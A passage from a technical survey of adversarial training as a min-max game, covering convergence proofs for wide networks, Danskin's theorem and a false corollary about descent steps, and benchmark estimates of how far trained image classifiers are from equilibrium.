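This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, so the learner's gradient can vanish only at a best response. If the adversary's side satisfies a similar inequality, every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium, and the solution concepts coincide. In the two-weight network, σ² = w₁² + w₂², which is zero at (0, 0), so the inequality fails at that point, where training got stuck.

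The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The loss is a strongly convex function of the learner's outputs, minus a strongly convex function of the adversary's, plus a term that is linear in each.
- Each network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLUs.
- The inputs have length 1 and are well spread over the input space.
- The initial weights are random draws from a bell curve that is narrow enough.
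- The number of hidden units is at least of order μ²n³/d, where d is the number of input features.
- The game has a Nash equilibrium.

With high probability, alternating gradient descent ascent then converges to a Nash equilibrium exponentially fast. In the alternating version, the learner takes a step first, and the adversary computes its gradient at the learner's new weights.

The proof has to show that σ stays positive throughout training. Random initialization makes σ positive at the start, and smoothness keeps it positive within some distance R of the initial weights. While the players stay within that distance, a weighted sum of their possible gains shrinks by a constant factor at every step, and a bound on their step lengths shrinks with it. The total distance they travel is at most the sum of a geometric series. If the bound falls by 10% at each step, for example, the total is at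 most ten times the first bound. In wide enough networks, the total is less than R, so the players never leave the region where σ is positive. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that this means the initial weights are already fairly close to an equilibrium.

The required width is far larger than the widths used in practice. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, n³/d is about 40 billion hidden units per player, if μ = 1 and we ignore constants. The first layer alone would have 125 trillion weights. If the inputs have length 1 but aren't known to be well spread, the bound on the width rises to order n⁴.

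### An adversary who acts on the inputs

In adversarial training, the adversary has no network of its own. It chooses a perturbation a, and the loss on an image x with label y is ℓ(h(x + a), y), where h is the learner's network. The learner's outputs on fixed inputs no longer determine the loss, because the adversary changes the inputs. The loss ℓ is also convex in the output, but the framework needs it to be concave for the player who maximizes.

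A better choice of F and G can't always solve this problem. For example, the ReLU game |a − w| can't be written as L(F(w), G(a)) with L continuous and convex-concave and the outputs of F and G filling compact convex sets. If it could, L would have a Nash equilibrium by Sion's theorem, and any w and a that produced it would be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which has none in pure strategies.

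Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list attacks on inputs among their applications, but in these the networks are already trained and the learner isn't a player. In one example, an attacker looks for a single perturbation that fools several models, while an opponent puts more weight on the models that are hardest to fool. In their theorem for games over inputs, each player has a separate network with fixed random weights. They tested it on rock-paper-scissors, where each player chose five numbers as inputs, and both players reached the equilibrium.

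Another of their examples gives the adversary a network that generates the altered inputs. The classifier still has to read those inputs, so both problems remain. The framework fits if the adversary's network instead outputs probabilities q₁, …, q_K for a fixed list of changes a₁, …, a_K. The expected loss on an image,

Σₖ qₖ · ℓ(h(x + aₖ), y),

is linear in the probabilities and convex in the learner's K outputs. This is a hidden convex-concave game, in which the adversary plays a mixed strategy. The 2025 theorem still doesn't cover it, because the term that couples the players isn't linear in the learner's outputs. The list would also be enormous. If an attack on CIFAR10 can change each value by any whole number from −8 to 8, there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible changes to each image.

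### Why width helps adversarial training

Proofs for adversarial training need less structure, because they ask only that the robust loss φ be nearly convex in the weights. A very wide network comes close to this because it can change its output while barely moving any single weight. Take m copies of the two-weight network, with the output

(1/√m) Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ,

and let every weight start at 1 or −1. To raise the output by 1, each weight has to move by only about 1/(2√m). A linear approximation in the weights then predicts the new output with an error of at most 1/(4√m), which is 0.25 for m = 1 and 0.0025 for m = 10,000.

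Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime, or lazy training. Since the output is nearly linear in the weights, the loss is nearly convex in w for any fixed perturbation a if ℓ is convex in the output. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is nearly convex too, however complicated the loss is as a function of a.

Gao, Cai and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) by treating training as online learning. At step t, the attack produces perturbations aₜ and the learner takes a gradient step on the loss f(w, aₜ). If the loss is nearly convex, the learner's average loss f(wₜ, aₜ) is at most ε above the average of f(w′, aₜ) for any fixed w′ near the initial weights. Since f(w′, aₜ) can't exceed the robust loss φ(w′), at some step the loss under the attack is at most ε above the lowest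 robust loss near the initial weights.

The theorem allows any attack, even one that leaves every image unchanged, but its guarantee covers only the attack used in training. For a ReLU network with H layers, the required width is of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where R limits how far the weights may move. With R = 1, ten layers and ε = 0.1, this is 10²³ units per layer, ignoring constants. The loss is low only if a robust network exists near the initial weights, and the general argument that one exists requires a width exponential in the number of input features.

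Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on the number of features for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs have length 1 and that any two are at least δ apart, and let the adversary move each by at most ρ. The width is polynomial in the number of features and in

(n/ε)^(1/γ), with γ = δ(δ − 2ρ).

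With ρ = 0.05, the exponent 1/γ is about 0.8 when δ = 1.2 and 50 when δ = 0.2. The exponent is likely to be large for spam filters and malware detectors, because messages from one template, or variants of one program, can be almost identical. The condition applies even to inputs with the same label. Zhang and colleagues found few close pairs in a sample of CIFAR10 images, and suggest leaving out the images in such pairs and counting them as errors.

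Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that in proofs for adversarial training, the goal is a minimizer of the robust loss, not an equilibrium. But when the robust loss φ(w) is close to zero, w is also part of an approximate equilibrium. If φ(w) ≤ ε and the loss is never negative, the adversary can't raise the loss above ε and the learner can't lower it below 0, so the exploitability of w with any allowed a is at most ε. The 2020 theorem therefore gives an approximate Nash equilibrium on the training sample if training uses the worst-case attack. If training uses PGD, φ(w) may be much higher than the loss PGD finds.

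Both proofs also use small training steps. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study a linear classifier with logistic loss, for which φ is exactly convex, on data that it can classify correctly under attack. For any constant step size and any fixed dataset of this kind, the robust loss eventually approaches zero at a rate of roughly 1/t after t steps. But the loss can rise infinitely often as it approaches zero, and for any number of steps there is a dataset on which it is still above a fixed positive level. A nearly convex φ therefore doesn't guarantee fast or steady progress with the step sizes used in practice.

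### A proof for any width

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) drops the width requirement and also analyses the PGD attack. The network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a number α between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. Only the hidden layer is trained, and the labels are 1 and −1.

For a score z and label y, the usual attack maximizes log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is convex in z. The modified attack maximizes −log(1 + e^(yz)), which is concave in z. Both functions rise as yz falls, so the same perturbation maximizes both, but the second is much steeper when the network is confidently right. At yz = 5 its slope has size 0.993, compared with 0.007 for the usual loss.

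In one experiment with the digits 0 and 1, an ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 0.3% under the usual PGD attack with a limit on Euclidean distance, and 25.6% under the modified one. But using the modified loss in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. With 16 attack steps, accuracy under attack was 48.8%, compared with 48.9% for the usual loss.

The new loss is concave in the score but not necessarily in the perturbation, since the score isn't linear in the input. The theorem therefore covers only attacks that push the score past zero by a margin of at least 2ν(1 − α) for weights scaled to a standard size, where ν is the size of the attack. With ν = α = 0.1, the margin is 0.18, while scores for inputs of length 1 can't exceed 1.1 under attack. Mianjy and Arora say that smaller output weights make the margin as small as desired, but these weights also shrink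 all the scores by the same factor, so the theorem still excludes the same attacks.

Under these conditions, adversarial training reaches a low error rate under attack on new data. The theorem doesn't show that the players approach an equilibrium. It also assumes that a linear classifier could separate the two classes with a margin γ larger than ν, in which case a linear filter would have been enough. Training needs on the order of 1/((γ − ν)²ε²) examples. For inputs of length at most 1, with γ = 0.2, ν = α = 0.1 and small initial weights, the bound requires about 310 million examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%.

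### Wide networks on new data

The proofs for very wide networks concern the loss on the training sample. A network in this regime can do well on ordinary new data and still be easy to attack. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that a single gradient step on the input can fool such networks after ordinary training.

When training stops can also matter. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study an idealized wide network that learns a smooth function from n noisy measurements. If ordinary training stops early enough, the squared error under attacks of size r is of the best possible order,

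r² + n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where s ≥ 1 measures the smoothness of the function. More data reduces only the second term. If training continues until the network fits the noisy measurements exactly, the error under attack diverges. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that adversarial training in this regime eventually makes the network less robust if it goes on too long.

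## Danskin's theorem and the gradient that adversarial training follows

After each attack, adversarial training holds the altered images fixed and takes a gradient step on the weights. The usual justification is John Danskin's theorem from the 1960s, which shows that this step follows the gradient of the robust loss φ when the worst attack is unique. When several attacks tie for worst, the step can raise φ. Training often works anyway. Optimization theory can explain why for smooth losses, but the explanation doesn't cover ReLU networks or attacks that stop at a poor local maximum.

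### The theorem

Danskin's theorem has three premises:

- The adversary chooses from a nonempty compact set.
- For each fixed a, the loss f(w,a) is differentiable in w.
- The gradient ∇_w f(w,a) is continuous in w and a together.

The loss doesn't have to be convex in w or concave in a. Let A\*(w) be the set of actions that maximize the loss against w. If w starts to move in a direction d, then φ changes at the rate

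φ′(w; d) = max over a in A\*(w) of d · ∇_w f(w,a).

If there is only one maximizer a\*, then φ has a gradient at w, and it equals ∇_w f(w,a\*).

The learner can therefore ignore how the worst attack changes with the weights. In the earlier game f(w,a) = −½w² + 2wa − a², φ(w) = ½w² has slope 1 at w = 1, where the best response is a = 1. Holding a at 1 and differentiating f with respect to w gives the same slope, −1 + 2 = 1.

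φ can have a corner where there are several maximizers. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives the example f(w,a) = wa with a between −1 and 1, for which φ(w) = |w|. At w = 0 every a is a maximizer, and φ rises at rate 1 in both directions.

### A false corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem. They state in a corollary that, for any perturbation that maximizes the loss on an image, a small step against the gradient in w at that perturbation lowers φ, provided the gradient isn't zero.

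Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. The last step of the proof is wrong. Mądry and colleagues put the gradient h into Danskin's formula and found that φ′(w; h) is at least ‖h‖², so moving along h raises φ. They concluded that moving against h lowers φ, but at a corner φ can rise in both directions. In Cevher's example, the attack a = 1 has gradient 1 at w = 0, where φ is at its minimum.

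The step can also fail when the learner still has room to improve. Suppose

f(w,a) = a₁w₁ + 2a₂w₂, with a₁ and a₂ between −1 and 1,

so that φ(w) = |w₁| + 2|w₂|. At w = (1, 0) the adversary chooses a₁ = 1, and every a₂ is equally good. The gradient in w is (1, 2) if a₂ = 1 and (1, −2) if a₂ = −1. A small step against (1, 2) lowers the loss under the first attack at rate 5 but raises it under the second at rate 3, so φ rises at rate 3. Reducing the step size doesn't help. A step along (−1, 0) would lower the loss under both attacks at rate 1.

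Danskin's formula also gives a test for when ties matter. A small step against a gradient g lowers φ if g · g′ is positive for every tied gradient g′, and raises it if any of these products is negative. Here (1, 2) · (1, −2) = −3, so a small step against either gradient raises φ. If all the tied gradients point in similar directions, the learner can use any of them to lower φ.

Exact ties that create corners are rare, because under the theorem's premises φ has a gradient at almost every w. But near-ties cause similar trouble. At w = (1, 0.01) the worst attack is unique and its gradient is (1, 2), yet a step against that gradient lowers φ only if the step size is below about 0.013. A step size of 0.1 raises φ from 1.02 to 1.28.

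For image classifiers, near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, although the perturbations were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones. Cevher reports the same pattern in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. These experiments don't measure how often the attacks' gradients in w conflict, which determines whether the step fails.

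### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues propose a different update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several attacks at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version that runs PGD from M different starting points and computes the gradients g₁, …, g_M of the loss in w. It then finds the weighted average

g = Σₘ αₘgₘ, with every αₘ ≥ 0 and Σₘ αₘ = 1,

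that has the smallest length, and moves the weights along −g/‖g‖.

In the two-weight example, the shortest average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), so DDi moves along (−1, 0). The method works in general because the shortest average g satisfies g · gₘ ≥ ‖g‖² for every m. If some gₘ didn't satisfy this, giving that gₘ slightly more weight would make the average shorter. A small enough step along −g therefore lowers the loss under all M attacks, unless g is zero. In that case, no direction lowers all M losses to first order.

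This guarantee covers only the attacks that PGD found, and each update needs M attacks and M gradients instead of one.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with ordinary PGD training. In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, DDi training was more stable and robustness rose faster early on. (Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using their mean and spread over the current batch of images.) But PGD training did better in networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, a co-author, says in his lecture that the lack of a descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

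DDi can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applied DDi to text classifiers, including one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. That classifier's average confidence was 99.97% on ordinary reviews and 99.91% on attacked ones, although its accuracy on ordinary reviews was only 87.9%. Many text attacks choose which words to replace by measuring how the model's confidence changes, so a model that is almost always certain gives them little information.

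The division by ‖g‖, not the averaging of attacks, caused the high confidence. Without that division, DDi's average confidence was 97.0% on ordinary reviews and 86.2% on attacked ones. Adding the same division to ordinary training, with no adversary, pushed confidence above 99.9% on both. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss normally shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Rescaling every gradient to length 1 probably raises confidence by keeping the steps large, so the weights can keep growing.

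### Why a step that raises the loss can still help

A second step in the two-weight example shows how training can recover. Starting from (1, 0) with step size 0.1, the learner steps against the gradient (1, 2) and reaches (0.9, −0.2), where φ has risen from 1 to 1.3. The worst attack is now a₂ = −1, with gradient (1, −2), and the next step reaches (0.8, 0), where φ is 0.8. The distance to the minimum at the origin fell at each step, from 1 to 0.92 and then to 0.8.

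The two steps together moved the weights along (−1, 0), as DDi would have done. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, might therefore have some of the same effect as DDi, and so might large batches. Suppose 100 images all have the tied gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and PGD picks one for each image at random. Stepping against the average gradient lowers φ if the second component of that average is between −½ and ½, which happens about 99% of the time.

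The general argument assumes that f is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ. Let a be any of the tied maximizers and g its gradient in w. Then for every w′,

φ(w′) ≥ f(w′,a) ≥ φ(w) + g · (w′ − w) − (ℓ/2)‖w′ − w‖².

The first inequality holds because φ is the maximum over all attacks, and the second because the downward curvature of f is at most ℓ. A vector g that satisfies the outer inequality for every w′ is a subgradient of φ. φ is weakly convex, meaning that adding (ℓ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex.

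If some nearby w′ has a much lower robust loss, the inequality implies that g · (w′ − w) is negative. A short step against g then brings the weights closer to w′, even if the step increases φ.

An attack that falls short of the maximum by δ adds only −δ to the right-hand side. Jin and colleagues use this to prove their guarantee for a learner with a nearly exact attack. They measure progress on a smoothed version of φ,

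φ̃(w) = min over w′ of φ(w′) + ℓ‖w′ − w‖².

If the learner takes T steps with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the average squared length of the gradient of φ̃ is at most

C/√T + 4ℓδ,

where C depends on the loss and the starting point. When this gradient is short, w is close to a point that is nearly stationary for φ.

More training removes the first term but not the second. With ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.04, which allows a gradient of length 0.2. Halving that length requires the attack's shortfall to be a quarter as large. The guarantee is also an average over the whole run, so φ can still rise at any step, including the last.

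In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss under attack fell steadily during training, and on CIFAR10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the step size. The sharp drops fit the theory, because a subgradient method with a fixed step size can keep jumping back and forth across a corner in the loss. But ordinary training on random batches also often produces such drops.

### ReLUs and unfinished attacks

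Mądry and colleagues pointed out two gaps in their own argument. The first is that Danskin's theorem requires a continuous gradient, but ReLUs and max-pooling units (which output the largest of several values) give the loss corners where the gradient jumps. The corners form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen point almost never lies on one, and Mądry and colleagues wrote that "we can assume that this will not be an issue in practice".

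An adversary doesn't choose at random, however, and the worst perturbation often lies exactly on a corner. Take

f(w,a) = 0.1w − |a − w|, with w and a between −1 and 1,

which a small ReLU network can compute. The adversary's best response is a = w, so φ(w) = 0.1w and the learner should lower w. Suppose PGD stops at a = w − 0.001. The attack falls short by only 0.001, but with a held fixed the slope in w is −0.9, so the learner raises w. If the loss had ½(a − w)² in place of |a − w|, the same attack would give a slope of 0.099, very close to the correct 0.1. Without smoothness, a tiny shortfall can reverse the direction of the step.

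The second gap is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations, chosen so that the local maximum is the worst attack in it. Training then makes progress against an adversary confined to that set.

But φ can rise at the same time. In the earlier game f(w,a) = 0.2wa − cos(a), suppose the learner is at w = −0.1 and PGD stops at the weaker local maximum, near a = π. The slope in w there is about 0.63, so the learner lowers w. At the worst attack, near −π, the slope has the opposite sign, so lowering w raises φ. Jin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here, because the shortfall δ is about 0.13, which makes the term 4ℓδ about 0.5, more than the square of the slope. In this game PGD ends near −π from about half of all starting points, so keeping the best of five random starts would miss the worst attack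 only about 3% of the time.

The attacks used in training don't fully maximize the loss. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a 7-step PGD attack like the one used in training, but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Their experiment with 100,000 starts suggests that PGD rarely misses a much stronger attack if it runs until the loss levels off, although the experiment can't rule out isolated maxima that gradient methods don't find.

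Even stronger attacks often stop too early. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) let two methods from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness, run for far more iterations than usual on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a subset of ImageNet. The number of iterations needed varied widely between images. The default limit mostly stopped the search too soon, and for some images even 500 or 1,000 iterations may have been too few. Liang, Liang and colleagues warn that an attack far from the maximum can give the learner a misleading subgradient. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to inexact attacks, but says that adversarial training still seems to produce robust networks in practice.

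### Measuring the quality of an attack

The learner can't calculate an attack's shortfall without knowing the true maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a substitute that needs only the gradient at the current perturbation. Their First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC, is

c(a) = max over allowed a′ of (a′ − a) · ∇ₐL.

This is the adversary's half of the definition of an ε-stationary point, applied to a single image. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the maximum has a simple formula:

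c(a) = ε‖∇ₐL‖₁ − a · ∇ₐL,

where ‖∇ₐL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 0.1, the slopes are 3 and −1, and the attack has raised both pixels by 0.1. Then c = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. All of it comes from the second pixel, which the attack should have lowered.

Wang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks on its test images with lower FOSC values caused more errors and higher losses. They also trained networks against 20-step PGD with step sizes from ε/8 to ε. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and the attacks at the end of their training had FOSC values closest to zero. The losses on the attacks at the end of training barely differed between step sizes, so FOSC predicted robustness better than the loss did.

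A low FOSC still doesn't prove that an attack is strong. In the cosine game with w = −0.1, the FOSC is zero at the local maximum near π, although the attack near −π is worse for the learner. With w = 0, it is also zero at a = 0, the adversary's worst choice. If a network is so confident that its loss is almost flat, even an unaltered image can have a FOSC near zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that if every attack has a FOSC of at most c, the average squared gradient of φ over training is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus

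2L²c/μ,

where L limits how fast the gradient in w changes with the input. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and is strongly concave in the perturbation, with curvature of at least μ, over the whole allowed set. There is then only one worst attack per image, so ties can't occur, and a low FOSC guarantees that the attack is close to it. But this assumption conflicts with Mądry and colleagues' measurements, which found many separate maxima around a single image.

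In the experiments, using a weak one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data made the final network more robust. The theory doesn't predict this, because its bound improves with better attacks. Wang and colleagues therefore stop PGD on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, and lower the threshold to zero over the course of training. With this method, a large CIFAR-10 network was 48.7% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Under another strong attack the gain was only half a percentage point, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

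Even an exact maximizer of the cross-entropy loss may not cause the most errors. Cevher's lecture gives an example with four labels. One perturbation makes the network assign probability 0.49 to the correct label and 0.51 to a wrong one. Another leaves 0.26 on the correct label and at most 0.25 on each of the others. The second has the higher loss, 1.35 compared with 0.71, but only the first makes the network misclassify the input.

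Cevher, Alexander Robey and others therefore have the attacker maximize the margin by which a wrong label beats the correct one, while the learner still minimizes cross-entropy. In the lecture's CIFAR-10 comparison, the best network trained this way with 20-step attacks was 45.3% accurate under AutoPGD, compared with 44.4% for 10-step PGD training. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the learner's gradient step here, because the attacker no longer maximizes the loss that the learner minimizes.

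## Whether adversarial training approaches an equilibrium

Adversarial training could approach a Nash equilibrium, a Stackelberg equilibrium, or only a stationary point of the surrogate loss. For ordinary image classifiers, it does not approach a Nash equilibrium, because the learner could gain a lot by changing its weights if the attack stayed fixed. It plausibly approaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, but only the adversary's side of that claim has been tested. Researchers can use stronger attacks to estimate how much the adversary could still gain, but nobody can compute the best weights to compare with the trained ones. If training uses a one-step attack, that attack can fall far short of the adversary's best response within a few hundred updates.

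### Alternating best responses in a linear game

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat adversarial training as a sequence of full best responses. In each round, the adversary finds the worst perturbations for the current model, and the learner then finds the best model for the altered data. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game that has a Nash equilibrium.

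The labels y in this game are 1 and −1. Feature i has mean yμᵢ and, given the label, is independent of the other features. The adversary can shift every feature by up to ε, and the learner minimizes a hinge loss with a penalty:

E[max(0, 1 − y w·(x + a))] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, so that the adversary can cancel or reverse its mean.

The worst perturbation is a = −yε sign(w), the same for all points with the same label. Suppose ε = 0.02 and a non-robust feature has μ = 0.01. If its weight is positive, the adversary moves its mean for label 1 from 0.01 to −0.01. The feature now correlates with the wrong label, so the learner's best response is a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the original mean the other way, to 0.03, and the learner returns to a positive weight. The weight alternates between −0.1 and 0.3 if this is the only feature, its values lie close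 to the mean, and λ = 0.1.

By itself, this argument doesn't rule out a weight becoming zero, which would stop the cycle. A second theorem does rule that out for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features whose means are below ε/2. If p isn't too high and both λ and the number of weak features are large enough, the weak features always keep a minimum share of the squared weights, and w never converges. For 2,000 weak features with the means above, the formula gives a minimum share of about 35%.

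At the Nash equilibrium, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by its mean. The feature then carries no information on average, so the learner gives it zero weight. The adversary has no reason to change the shift, because a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that all Nash equilibria of the game have the same weights w. The learner can find w by minimizing the robust loss φ, which is the loss under the worst perturbation. This loss is convex here, and a formula for the worst perturbation makes it possible to write φ down directly.

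They compared the two procedures on synthetic data with 2,000 features, the same means and limit, and p = 0.7. Alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. Minimizing φ directly gave 70% accuracy in both cases, the most that the one robust feature allows. On the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with a limit of 64/255 per pixel, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with direct minimization.

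Each MNIST round took five gradient steps on the weights. With one step per round, the two procedures were about equally robust. Alternating training lost 10 percentage points with a second step and almost 20 with a third. Danskin's theorem explains this pattern, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. After an exact attack, a single gradient step on the altered data is a step down φ. In the one-feature example, the slope is about 0.01 just above zero and −0.03 just below it, so each small step moves the weight towards zero. With a step size of 0.1, the weight ends within about 0.003 of zero.

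Practical adversarial training also takes one step on each batch before attacking the next, so it is closer to minimizing φ than to alternating best responses. The non-convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply to it directly. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners may not reach the exact best responses that the theorem assumes.

### Measuring exploitability

In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of a pair (w,a) is

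[φ(w) − f(w,a)] + [f(w,a) − min over w′ of f(w′,a)].

The first bracket is the adversary's remaining gain, which researchers can estimate by running a stronger attack on the trained network. The second bracket is the learner's remaining gain, which they can estimate by holding the altered images fixed and searching for a network that does better on them. Both estimates are lower bounds because neither search is sure to find a best response.

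Results that Mądry and colleagues reported for another purpose allow a rough estimate of how much the learner could gain by switching networks. Their CIFAR10 network was 50.0% accurate against a 7-step PGD attack targeting it, but 64.2% accurate on images altered to fool an independently trained copy. The copy presumably classifies about half of those images correctly, so a learner who had deployed it could gain about 14 points by switching to the other network while the attack stayed fixed. The adversary could gain at least 4 points by running PGD for 20 steps. The exploitability, which is the sum of these two gains, is therefore at least about 18 points of test accuracy.

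The learner's gain may be even larger on the training images. A big enough network can memorize any fixed set of altered images, unless the adversary has made two images with different labels identical. The learner's best response to such a set has a loss near zero, so training can be near a Nash equilibrium only if the robust loss is near zero.

At a Stackelberg equilibrium only the adversary's gain has to be zero, as long as w minimizes φ.

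### What stronger attacks still gain

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) gives current figures for the adversary's gain. Pan and Yao trained networks with 21 methods under the same conditions, three times each, and tested every network with PGD and with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. Averaged weights are a running average of the weights over training, and the method SSAT trains with one-step attacks.

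| Training method | Dataset | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 46.3 | 44.3 |
| PGD, averaged weights | CIFAR-10 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| PGD, averaged weights | CIFAR-100 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 26.9 |
| PGD, averaged weights | Tiny-ImageNet | 26.4 | 26.2 | 19.8 |
| SSAT | CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 38.3 |

For networks trained with PGD, an adversary who starts from a 10-step PGD attack can gain another 4 to 7 points. Running PGD five times as long accounts for at most 2 of these. The rest come from switching to AutoAttack, which includes attacks that maximize objectives other than cross-entropy. For SSAT the total gain is 14 points, so a test with PGD alone would rank SSAT above ordinary PGD training, although SSAT is less robust.

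Before AutoAttack became standard, many published accuracy figures came from attacks that were much further from the adversary's best response. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) summarizes a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein retested 49 defences with AutoAttack. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 defences and more than 30 for eight.

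The RobustBench leaderboard now ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, with a mean accuracy of 53.4% under attack. The best model has an accuracy of 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, so even its robust loss on new images is far from zero.

It is harder to check whether w minimizes φ. A network isn't optimal if another of the same architecture is more robust, and the benchmark includes an example. Averaging the weights raised the accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% under AutoAttack. This fits the theory that gradient steps on φ jump back and forth across its corners, since averaging would cancel the jumps. But these are test accuracies, so the unaveraged weights might still have had the lower robust loss on the training sample.

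### Maximizing the loss and maximizing errors

In the 2024 paper on which the non-zero-sum talk is based, Alexander Robey, Cevher and colleagues argue that the standard game gives the adversary the wrong goal. Both players care about errors, but the error count has jumps and is flat between them, so its gradient is useless for training. Practitioners replace it with a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error count. Lowering this bound limits the learner's errors, but an adversary who raises it may not cause any.

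The conflict in Cevher's four-label example grows with the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, a perturbation that makes them all almost equally likely gives a cross-entropy of about log 1000 = 6.9, even if the correct label is still slightly ahead. A perturbation that causes an error by raising one wrong label just above the correct one can give a cross-entropy of only about 0.7.

With two labels, a perfect cross-entropy attack can't miss an error, because the loss rises exactly as the correct label's lead falls. With K labels, the model always predicts the correct one if its probability is above ½ and never does if it is below 1/K. The attack can therefore miss an error only if the highest loss it finds is between log 2 and log K, or between 0.69 and 2.30 for CIFAR-10's ten labels.

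Robey, Cevher and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that training on a surrogate removes all guarantees of robustness. Every misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the error rate under attack is at most φ(w)/0.69, where φ(w) is the robust loss. A robust loss of 0.07 would guarantee an error rate of about 10% or less. The bound guarantees nothing when φ is above 0.69, and it is unreliable if the attack doesn't find the highest loss.

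Their alternative changes only the adversary's goal, from cross-entropy to the margin by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's. The adversary searches separately for each wrong label and uses the perturbation with the largest margin. A positive margin means an error, so an exact search finds an error whenever one exists. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the learner still commits first, as in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg model. The learner's loss is still an upper bound on the errors, and a tighter one than φ, because the loss at this perturbation can't exceed the highest loss.

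The resulting attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, one for each wrong label. Cevher and his co-authors tested it on nine leading RobustBench models. With 30 steps and no restarts, BETA brought every model's accuracy to within 0.17 points of its accuracy under AutoAttack, which used 100 steps and five restarts. This agreement suggests that both attacks are close to the adversary's best response on these models, but both could miss the same perturbations because AutoAttack includes a search much like BETA's.

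The fairest measure of a network's robustness is its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tested. At the best checkpoint, this was only slightly higher for 10-step BETA training (44.3%) than for 10-step PGD training (43.6%). At the last checkpoint, it was 44.1% for BETA and 39.5% for PGD, so the BETA objective mainly prevented the loss of robustness on new data that occurs late in PGD training.

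*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack that maximizes the difference between the two labels' probabilities instead of their scores. In Cevher's four-label example, this difference is 0.02 for the perturbation that fools the network and −0.01 for the one with the higher cross-entropy, so the attack selects the first. On leading RobustBench models, it was consistently stronger than earlier individual attacks.

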